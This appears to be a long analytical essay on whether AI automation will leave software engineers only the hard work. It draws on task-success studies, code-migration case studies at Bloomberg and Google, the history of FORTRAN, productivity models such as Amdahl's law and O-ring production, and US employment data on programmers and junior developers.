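An engineer who said in 2023 that AI could handle only boilerplate, and who says so again today, may mean different tasks each time. The line between easy and hard tasks can move because models improve, because engineers reshape tasks to suit the models, or because people change what they call routine. Better models count against the residue view. When engineers reshape a task, they may still be doing the hard part themselves, and a change in what people call routine is not evidence about models or engineers.

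### Better models: a wave or a tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways models could get better at work. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, but only on a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, they improve gradually on a wide range of tasks. Engineers would keep their hard tasks for years and then lose them suddenly in a wave, whereas in a tide they would see models get somewhat better at everything each year.

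The researchers, who work at MIT FutureTech, took their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. GPT-5 wrote six realistic examples of each task. The researchers used up to two examples per task, and five of 41 models answered each example in no more than 700 words. The models dated from June 2023 to August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that they came from AI. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient. An 8 meant that the answer matched an average worker's quality, and a 9 meant that it was better than that. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations, and the median task would take a person 2.75 hours.

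The leading models' success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across all the models, success was only six or seven percentage points lower on tasks that take people ten times as long.

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR, but with length in tenfold steps instead of doublings:

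log-odds of success = *a* − *s* · log₁₀(human time)

They found an *s* of 0.27. METR's curves for single models are much steeper, since a fall of 0.6 per doubling is equivalent to an *s* of about 2. To see the difference, suppose that two models both pass 60% of 90-minute tasks, one on a shallow curve (0.27) and one on a steep curve (2). An improvement then adds 2 to the log-odds of every task:

| Human time | Shallow curve, before and after | Steep curve, before and after |
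|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 66% → 94% | 92% → 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% → 92% | 60% → 92% |
| 15 hours | 53% → 89% | 17% → 60% |
| 150 hours | 47% → 87% | 3% → 17% |

On the shallow curve, success rates rise by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points at every task length, so easy and hard tasks improve together. On the steep curve, the largest gains shift to longer tasks with each improvement. Nine-minute tasks had little left to gain and 150-hour tasks stay mostly out of reach, while 15-hour tasks gain 43 points. Another improvement of the same size would take the 150-hour tasks from 17% to 60%.

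In the MIT data, newer models did better than older ones at every task length, and the slope of success against length was almost the same for both. Larger models' advantage over smaller ones was mostly on short tasks.

A shallow curve also makes time horizons misleading. By the MIT figures, the length of task that models complete at any chosen success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest 3.6 months, and grows more than 20-fold each year. But success on any given task rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. When the curve is nearly flat, even a small rise in success greatly increases the length of task that models complete at a given rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

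Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the leading models will complete most of these tasks with 88% to 97% success. The odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If that rate continues, success on a task of median length would rise from 57% in mid-2024 to about 93% by the start of 2030. For work as good as an average employee's, the projected range is 85% to 96%. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. An earlier version of the study, described in ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), projected 80% to 95% by 2029. Another year of growth at the same rate would raise that range to 86% to 97%, which is close to the newer forecast even though the newer version covers twice as many tasks.

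### What the MIT tasks leave out

The study used tasks that suit language models. GPT-4 kept the 63% of O*NET tasks on which it predicted a model would save at least 10% of the time. According to *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the earlier version, GPT-4's instructions were to count technology likely to arrive within one or two years. GPT-5 then kept only examples that a model could complete in text and that contained all the necessary information, so almost none were missing specifications. An example about a payments database would have to state which records matter and how long customers can wait, although finding that out is much of the job.

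The 700-word limit may also have made long tasks look easier than they are. One task, which would take a person a week, was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturing company, with a curriculum, selection criteria and a plan to measure the results. A short answer can describe such a programme well enough for a reader to accept it, but a person who spent a week on it would probably also ask the managers whether they could spare the staff. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the limit may not have mattered much, but models may also write less when given a limit.

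Minimal sufficiency is a low standard. Across all models, 60% of answers met it, but only 27% were better than an average worker's. A barely sufficient status report may be good enough, but a switch-over plan that meets the same standard could still lose payments. The evaluators only read the answers and could not run a plan to see what went wrong.

In the Remote Labor Index, people judge finished freelance projects. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard in October 2025, while the MIT curve implies a success rate of about 65% in the third quarter of that year for tasks as long as the index's median project. Part of the gap is explained by the inclusion of video and 3D design projects, but a finished piece of work also requires much more than a written answer to a work problem.

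Real software work may well follow a steeper curve. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's original data with their own method, they got an *s* of 1.08, four times the figure for their own data. Errors in people's time estimates could flatten a curve, but by their calculation the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think the kind of task is a more likely reason. In their model, the curve is steep if longer tasks contain many more steps that all have to go right, as in most programs. Even in the MIT data, architecture and engineering had one of the steepest slopes, at 0.34. Models may therefore improve at writing about engineering across tasks of all lengths at once, but master short tasks well before long ones when doing the engineering itself.

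A projected 93% success rate would also be less impressive in a long project, since ten such tasks in a row would all succeed only about 48% of the time. Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that Mertens himself warned against treating the success rates as the share of tasks companies can or should automate today.

### Reshaping a task to suit the model

A task can become easier for models even if the models stay the same. Engineers can write down what the result must do, build tests for it, and divide the work into modules, which are parts small enough to change and test separately. For the payments database, the preparation might look like this:

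| Part of the migration | Preparation | Check that an agent can run |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a stored procedure | Record the old version's inputs and outputs | The new version gives the same outputs |
| Designing the switch-over | List what must always hold; separate copying, comparing and rerouting | No payment disappears when a simulated server fails |
| Diagnosing corruption under load | Save live requests for replay | The replay reproduces the fault, and the fix removes it |
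| Deciding whether to migrate | Write down costs, deadlines and acceptable risks | None that settles the question |

The switch-over changes most, because a vague demand for safety becomes a list of conditions to test. But the tests cover only the failures somebody has thought of, so whoever writes the list takes on much of the difficulty.

Two large migrations at Bloomberg, the financial data company, show how much such checks can matter. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to move thousands of the company's C++ projects to a standard build system, which controls how source code becomes a finished program. The model only read each project's old build instructions and filled in a structured form. Fixed templates produced the new files from the form, and the system then built the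 project and ran its tests before asking the project's owners to review the changes.

The other migration changed how Python programs bundle the code they depend on. These programs varied too much for templates, so the model wrote the changes itself. A wrong choice could pass every automatic check and fail only when the owners actually used the program.

The owners merged 34.2% of the C++ changes and 10.5% of the Python changes. They never decided on most of the rest, since neither migration was urgent. When they did decide, they accepted 81% of the C++ changes and 33% of the Python changes. The C++ changes came mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Python changes from the newer Opus 4.6, so the less capable model's changes were accepted more often. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the checks, although the C++ projects were also more alike and had a part-time engineer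 to support their reviews.

At Bloomberg the line moved in both directions. As the models improved, the engineers removed some of the code that had compensated for earlier models' mistakes, and the precision of their documentation became the limiting factor. But they stopped using a model to sort projects by type, because it could classify the same project differently on different runs. They also never let a model decide whether a change was correct. For one group of C++ projects, strict company standards had made the old files so regular that a program could convert them without a language model.

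### Who does the preparation

A central team at Bloomberg used to publish migration instructions, and every other team would run into the same problems separately. Now the central team adds each solution to the templates, prompts and checks, so it helps with all later projects. Corchero and colleagues count about 4,300 lines of ordinary code in the Python tool, 3,600 lines of prompts and reference documents, and only 230 lines that deal with the model.

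So much preparation makes the most sense when many projects share a problem. Bloomberg's engineers did not build special tools for a type of project if they had only about 20 of them or fewer. They estimated that migrating a Python project by hand takes one or two days, so tools for 20 projects could save at most 40 days. A bank has only one payments database, but thorough preparation may still be worthwhile there because a failure would be so expensive, or because the database contains thousands of similar pieces of code.

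*Fine-tuned LLM-based Code Migration Framework* (2025) describes a database migration with many similar pieces. One expert spent six sprints (short planning periods, often two weeks each) preparing 32,000 examples to train and test a model. The trained model then saved an expert several months of converting about 27,000 files by hand. The preparation may therefore have used up a good part of the time saved the first time the model was used.

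Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* that three developers carried out 39 migrations in a year, with a model generating 74% of the code changes. The developers estimated that using the model halved the total time. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) adds that simple prompting was enough only for the simplest migrations, and that people still did most of the review and rollout.

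Agents can do part of the preparation too. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the agents' surroundings, not their ability. The engineers divided large goals into small blocks. They also allowed each part of the program to depend on others only in a fixed order, and agents wrote the tools that enforced this order. The team gave agents access to the program's logs and measurements, so the agents could check whether they had met a request such as making the service start within 800 milliseconds.

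Lopopolo works for a company that sells coding agents, and his team started from an empty project, so they had no old code to understand. He says nobody yet knows how well the design of such a program will stay coherent over several years.

An agent can even write the specification. In six of the student projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examines, agents had submitted every specification, and one student wrote only "you can write the spec" in the prompt. A specification like that can reveal the agent's assumptions, but it can't contain anything that only the student knew. In a bank, somebody would still have to tell the agent how long customers can wait.

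It is less clear how much good specifications help. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), 11.8% of commits were bug fixes in projects with the best specifications, compared with 20.4% in those with the worst. But the projects with the best specifications also had four times as many contributors, so they may simply have been better run. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), developers said that specifications made agents more reliable but added to the work of planning and review. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) cites research in which unnecessary requirements in the instructions made agents less likely to succeed.

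### Coders, programmers and developers

Programmers held a version of the residue view in the early 1950s. Most wrote in the computer's own instructions or a thin shorthand for them, and considered this a creative art. They welcomed mechanical help with drudgery. But they thought it arrogant to suppose that a machine could do the inventive work of making a program efficient, as John Backus, who led IBM's FORTRAN project, recalled in a talk transcribed in *Backus Priesthood* (2022).

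The programmers who doubted automatic programming had evidence. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) reports that the automatic systems of the time slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Enthusiasts also claimed that these systems had almost human abilities, when many were awkward tools for clerical work. The programmers were right about the systems they had seen, but they wrongly concluded that no machine would ever write efficient programs.

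FORTRAN's compiler took over some of the inventive work of programming. Backus and his colleagues feared that people would reject it if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so they put most of their effort into efficiency. The compiler could apply long, complicated techniques that a person would not have had the time or inclination to work out. Backus was not a neutral judge of his critics, but compilers did spread, and few programmers today choose machine instructions by hand. Choosing them well is as complicated as ever, but people call it routine because a program does it.

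The job title also changed, from "coder" to "programmer". According to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Session*, Backus said the new title sounded like a better class of work and compared the change to calling janitors custodians.

US statistics now distinguish similarly between programmers and software developers. Programmers write code from specifications drawn up by developers and others, according to the job description on the AI Work Index, a website that reuses official data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of programmers would fall by 9.6% between 2023 and 2033, while the number of developers would rise by 17.9%. This looks like good evidence for the residue view, since routine coding would decline while the harder work grew.

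But the number in each group depends partly on how employers describe their jobs. In 2024 there were 121,200 programmers and, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, about 1.69 million developers. If one programmer in ten became a "developer" with the same duties, the number of programmers would fall by 10% and that of developers would rise by only 0.7%. Some programmers also become developers as they gain experience. A fall in the number of programmers could therefore come from automation, promotion or a change of title, and these totals don't show how much each contributed.

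### Whether the residue view could ever be wrong

If people redefine "hard" after every advance to mean whatever machines can't yet do, no evidence can count against the residue view. Machines can't do the hard part by definition, and that was just as true in 1954. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will always move on to higher-level decisions has a similar problem.

Somebody who holds the residue view can avoid this by naming tasks and a date, for example "agents won't reliably design switch-overs before 2030." People sometimes admit that such claims have failed. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post that attacked forecasts of very rapid AI progress, now has a note from 2026 that reads "It looks like I was wrong!"

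Others say only that people will always have some hard work to do, without specifying what. When accused of redefining hard work, they point out that new hard work does appear. Their best example is reviewing what agents produce, which few engineers had to do before 2023.

The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) supports them. At a large software company, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Over half said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Developers who used AI to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up. These are self-reported impressions, but they describe a change in the work itself, not just in what it is called.

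Records from another company show the same pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a firm that set out to double the number of code changes per engineer. After ten months it had nearly done so, and each reviewer was handling roughly twice as many changes. But this measures only the number of reviews, which may not have become harder.

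The same company moved much of this new work to machines. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more changes than human reviews, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, although some faults take longer to appear. At OpenAI, human testing became the bottleneck for Lopopolo's team. The team then gave agents the means to test the product themselves and handed them almost all the reviewing.

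Reviewing agents' code is therefore new work, and often hard, but people may not always have to do it. That depends on whether new work appears faster than machines take it over, which a company could measure in hours. Suppose agents save a team 100 hours of coding a week and create 40 hours of human review. If the team doubles its output a year later and review takes 80 hours, the need for people is growing with the output. If review takes only ten hours, machines are taking over the new work faster than it appears. Someone who holds the residue view can make it testable by saying in advance which result they expect.

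## What happens to engineers when routine work is automated

Whether companies will still need skilled engineers depends only partly on what models can do. A model that does only half of an engineer's job could still put many engineers out of work if customers don't want much more software than they already buy. Engineers could also keep their jobs for years after a model can do all their work. Answering this question therefore takes some economics, as well as evidence about what has happened to engineers so far.

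### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a share *f* of the time becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Brooks's arithmetic is the special case in which the faster part takes no time at all. For the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, with coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time, the limits are:

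| Share of time AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 61% | 1.44 | 2.22 | 2.56 |

Estimates of how much time engineers spend coding vary, and much of the variation comes from what researchers count as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reviews these studies and finds that surveys that list activities in detail put coding at 11% to 16% of the week, while a broad definition that includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) puts it above 60%. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers at Microsoft, coding took about 11% of the week, debugging 9% and code review 5%. An autocomplete tool mostly speeds up coding, but an agent that also debugs and reviews code affects about 25% of the week, so the higher estimates are more relevant to agents.

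Faster coding can create more work for reviewers, which reduces the overall gain. Agents can also take over some of the work besides coding, which raises the limit on that gain.

The number of engineers companies employ depends on how much more software customers buy as it gets cheaper, as well as on how much more each engineer produces. Suppose each engineer produces 2.56 times as much and the price of software falls in proportion. If a 1% fall in price makes customers buy about 0.5% more, companies need 37% fewer engineers. If it makes them buy 1.5% more, companies need 60% more engineers. If each engineer produces only 1.10 times as much, companies need about 5% fewer engineers in the first case and 5% more in the second.

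Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect growing demand to keep engineers busy, point out that the number of programmers in the US grew from almost none around 1950 to millions, even as programming became far more productive. Leland Crane and Paul Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, are less sure. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), they say that employment could rise or fall, and that growth is more likely in the long run because businesses need time to develop new products.

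### When every step has to be right

Amdahl's law is about time, but poor quality in one step can also spoil the rest. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The economist Michael Kremer used the name in 1993 for a model of production in which the value of the result is the product of the quality of every step:

value = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

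One very bad step ruins the result, however good the others are. As *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* points out, nobody wants a drummer who is on the beat only most of the time. Similarly, a payments migration is worth little if the switch-over loses payments, even if the data-access code is excellent.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among her tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others and does them better.

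For example, suppose an engineer divides her time equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is the square root of the share of her time it gets. Each then has a quality of 0.5. If a machine takes over one task, she can spend a third of her time on each of the other three, and their quality rises to 0.58. The whole project improves even if the machine's quality is only 0.4, which is worse than hers was. These numbers are invented, but they show how the standard for the machine rises as it takes over more:

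| Task the machine takes over | Quality it needs to make this worthwhile |
|---|---|
| First | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.50 |
| Last | 1.00 |

A machine with a quality of 0.9 would take over three of the tasks, and she could do the last one perfectly by spending all her time on it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when a machine takes over part of their job, because the value of the whole product now depends on the tasks they still do. They also argue that just adding up the tasks AI can do produces forecasts of job losses that are too high.

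This is the best economic argument for the labour claim, but it depends on the machine staying below the worker's standard on at least one task. In the example, the engineer is most valuable just before the machine can do her last task perfectly, and after that the company doesn't need her. The model also assumes that the company uses the time she saves to improve the product. A bank might do that for its payment ledger, but it might employ fewer people on an internal dashboard that is already good enough.

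### Runs of adjacent steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show why companies may give AI some steps that engineers do better. If AI does one step alone, a person has to check the output. If AI does several adjacent steps, the person may only have to check the final result. A company can therefore save time by giving AI a step that an engineer does better, if AI also does the steps on either side.

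Suppose an engineer has to document a short stored procedure, rewrite it for a new database and write tests for it. Each check of the AI's work takes her 30 minutes, and when the work is wrong she runs the AI again and repeats the check. The AI gets the documentation and the tests right 90% of the time, but the rewrite only 70%. Using AI for the rewrite alone would take her 43 minutes on average (30/0.7), compared with 35 minutes by hand, so she should do it herself.

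With AI on the other two steps, the whole job then takes her about 102 minutes (33 + 35 + 33). But if AI does all three steps and she checks only the end result, it takes about 53 minutes:

30 / (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 53

She saves time by giving up the rewriting, the step she does better. The saving depends on the final check being about as easy as checking one step. If the final check took her more than about 58 minutes, she would do better to keep the rewriting. Many errors in a payments system are hard to see in the finished product, so chains of steps may have to be short there.

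Chains also make sudden changes more likely. In this example, AI's success rate at rewriting could rise from 10% to 35% without changing what the engineer does. At about 36%, the chain becomes faster and she stops rewriting procedures. Employment could therefore stay steady for years before the job changed rapidly, even if models improved smoothly.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested the theory by combining ratings of which tasks AI can do with records of what people use Claude for. They took the order of steps from documented business processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. People used AI for adjacent steps far more often than chance would predict, and they were more likely to use it for a step when they also used it for the neighbouring ones. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that AI did any of those steps worse than a person would have.

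### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Automation can change who is qualified for a job as well as how much work there is. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They assume that each worker has to do every task in the job that a machine can't. If a machine takes over the simpler tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Automating the expert tasks has the opposite effect.

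Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results:

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers mostly took over | Simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Expert tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, weighing and stocking |
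| Employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

To test the idea on other occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They treated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. Where the remaining tasks required more expertise, pay generally rose and employment fell. Independently of expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because the clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

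Software could follow either pattern. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that writing boilerplate is a simple task for senior engineers but an expert one for juniors, because writing working code was the main thing juniors could offer. They expect senior pay to rise and junior pay to fall, while more people who know what they want to build but have little technical skill may enter the field.

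In a payments migration, the effect on engineers would depend on which work agents took over. If agents wrote the data-access code and left engineers to design the switch-over, the engineers' job would become more like an accounting clerk's. If agents also designed the switch-over, and people mainly collected information from other departments and approved the results, it would become more like an inventory clerk's. Something similar happened to taxi drivers when satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, which Thompson said in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* brought in many more drivers at lower pay.

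Accounting clerks are good evidence that experts can remain necessary and earn more after automation. But there were almost a third fewer clerks in 2018 than in 1980, so automation can leave a job necessary and better paid and still be bad for many of the people who do it.

### Code written and software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the best large study of output so far, covering more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. It then compared how much each developer's activity changed with the change for their match, and measured the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

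People often quote three numbers from this study: an eightfold increase in code, a 180% increase in coding activity and a 30% increase in releases, meaning published versions of a program. They don't all measure the effect of the same tools:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
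| Agents working alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |
| All three together | 17.3 times | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor compare an eightfold increase in code with a 30% increase in releases, but the two figures are for different sets of tools. The eightfold increase is the 741% for agents that work alongside the developer, and releases increased by 20% with those agents. The 30%, like the 180%, is a total for all the tools, which the researchers get by adding the separate effects. The matching total for code is a 17-fold increase. Comparing figures for the same tools therefore strengthens their point that releases grew much less than code.

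Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the difference by the human work that each stage still needs. They fitted a formula to the results for autocomplete. If the output of one stage grows by a factor of *g*, the output of the next grows by

(0.75/*g*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

However large *g* is, this never exceeds about 1.59. There are five such steps from lines of code to releases, so by this formula unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did everything else as before.

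Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. They probably sped up some of the later stages too, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the final product. Their formula is a simplification with only two fitted numbers, but the results for agents suggest that today's 30% may not be a permanent limit.

The study has other weaknesses. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and they may have done so just before a busy period. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging programs, raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for agents working alongside developers. The data on developers end in December 2025, before the newest models, and exclude most software that companies write for their own use.

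More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 before mid-2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, whereas companies still have plenty of work that software could do.

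### A company that doubled its output

From January 2024 to April 2026, He and colleagues followed developers at the company that set out to double its engineers' code changes. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used developers who weren't using AI in the same months to allow for other changes at the company.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, 1.46 times, to AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adopting AI of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. Those methods may understate a gain that grows as people use AI more, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

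Pull requests for new features rose by a factor of 2.1 and those for bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, which suggests that AI helped with more than boilerplate. But these categories were based on titles and similar clues, so they don't show how hard the work was. AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could have been due to chance. This fits the argument that old systems depend on knowledge nobody has written down, although the newer projects also used more modern technology.

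Adopting AI raised output by 27% for engineers below senior level and by 42% for senior engineers, but the difference could be due to chance. Managers gained the most, at 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute more.

Automated reviews at the company went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Machines were doing most of the extra review work within a year of mid-2025, when an observer could reasonably have predicted a growing need for human reviewers.

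The company doesn't seem to have needed fewer developers. Its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per active developer roughly doubled, which implies that about 1.5 times as many people were submitting changes. Some of them may have been managers, and a growing software company might have hired more people anyway. The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

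### Employment of programmers

Crane and Soto looked for an effect across the whole US economy, using a monthly government survey of households to track employment in occupations that involve a lot of programming. Since programmers often work in industries that grow or shrink for other reasons, they calculated how many programmers there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. They compared employment growth before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

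The number of programmers was still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than before, after adjusting for changes in their industries. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* describes the same result. If growth fell from 6% to 3% a year, for example, there would be about 8% fewer jobs after three years than if it had stayed at 6%.

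AI may not have caused all of this. The comparison controls for changes that affected whole industries, but not for anything else that reduced demand for programmers across industries at the same time. The timing is also a little early. In 2022 most developers who used AI had only autocomplete, which raised releases by about 10% in the GitHub study, and capable agents arrived much later. Employers may have slowed hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

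Some evidence suggests that employers cut staff based on what they expect AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Employers can also exaggerate AI's role to make cuts sound better to investors. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may under-report, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI affects employment more through slower hiring than through layoffs.

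Employment figures are therefore weak evidence about what models can do. A company may keep its experts even if a model could do their work, because it hasn't tried the model, doesn't trust it or needs a person to be legally responsible. Managers who overestimate a model may also cut jobs that it can't do. So neither steady employment nor layoffs can settle whether models have the limit that the residue view claims.

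The advantage of combining people and AI can also be temporary. Autor and Thompson cite chess and Go, where teams of people and machines briefly beat both people and machines playing alone, until the machines improved and human partners no longer helped. Engineers working with AI may currently get more done than either could alone, but we can't tell from this how long the advantage will last. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

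### Where future experts will come from

Employment has fallen most clearly among beginners. *A proposal* (2026), a blog post about hiring junior engineers, cites Stanford research showing that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while hiring of senior engineers continued to grow. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a similar fall among young developers, although US software job listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (2026) reported in December that listings for beginners had fallen by 27% in four years and that senior pay had jumped.

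This looks more like what happened to the accounting clerks than the inventory clerks, because entry has become harder and experts earn more. But it doesn't fit the part of Autor and Thompson's forecast in which more people enter the field. Those people may exist under other job titles, such as an accountant who builds her own tools with an agent. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, describes another possibility. If a company combines an automated task with a senior job, the senior job can survive while the junior job that used to include the task disappears.

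The cause of the weak hiring is still uncertain. The number of young developers peaked in late 2022, before AI could do much of their work, so other factors probably contributed. *A proposal* suggests that employers also don't know how to interview for the new job, now that a coding test reveals so little. The same post reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the engineers Anthropic hires, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it hires fewer juniors. A company that tripled its total hiring would show the same fall while hiring as many juniors as before.

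If companies keep hiring fewer junior engineers, the effect on the number of senior engineers will take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior engineers, and each year 40 leave and 40 juniors who have trained for six years replace them. If companies halve junior hiring for five years, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for the first six years, then falls by 20 a year for five years, to 900. Once employers notice the shortage, they need another six years to train replacements. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI coding tools broke the engineering career ladder*, reports that the reduction in junior hiring is already affecting higher levels of the profession.

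Each company has a reason to let others train juniors, who may leave as soon as they become valuable. Autor and Thompson point out that companies can't all hire only people who gained their experience elsewhere. They expect new forms of training, like medical residencies and flight simulators, to appear if experts remain valuable enough. AI may also help beginners learn faster. They cite research in which it sped up new customer service workers' progress towards mastery.

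Training for the hard part of engineering would probably differ from writing boilerplate. *A proposal* recommends an interview in which one language model plays a customer and the candidate uses another to build what the customer needs. The candidate has to find out what that is, which tests whether they can work without a specification. A similar exercise could train junior engineers, although a simulated customer can't teach them why a particular bank built its payments system the way it did.

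A company that expects to keep needing senior engineers has good reason to keep training beginners. If it stops, it is either relying on other companies to train them or betting that models will be able to do senior engineers' work before there is a shortage of senior engineers.
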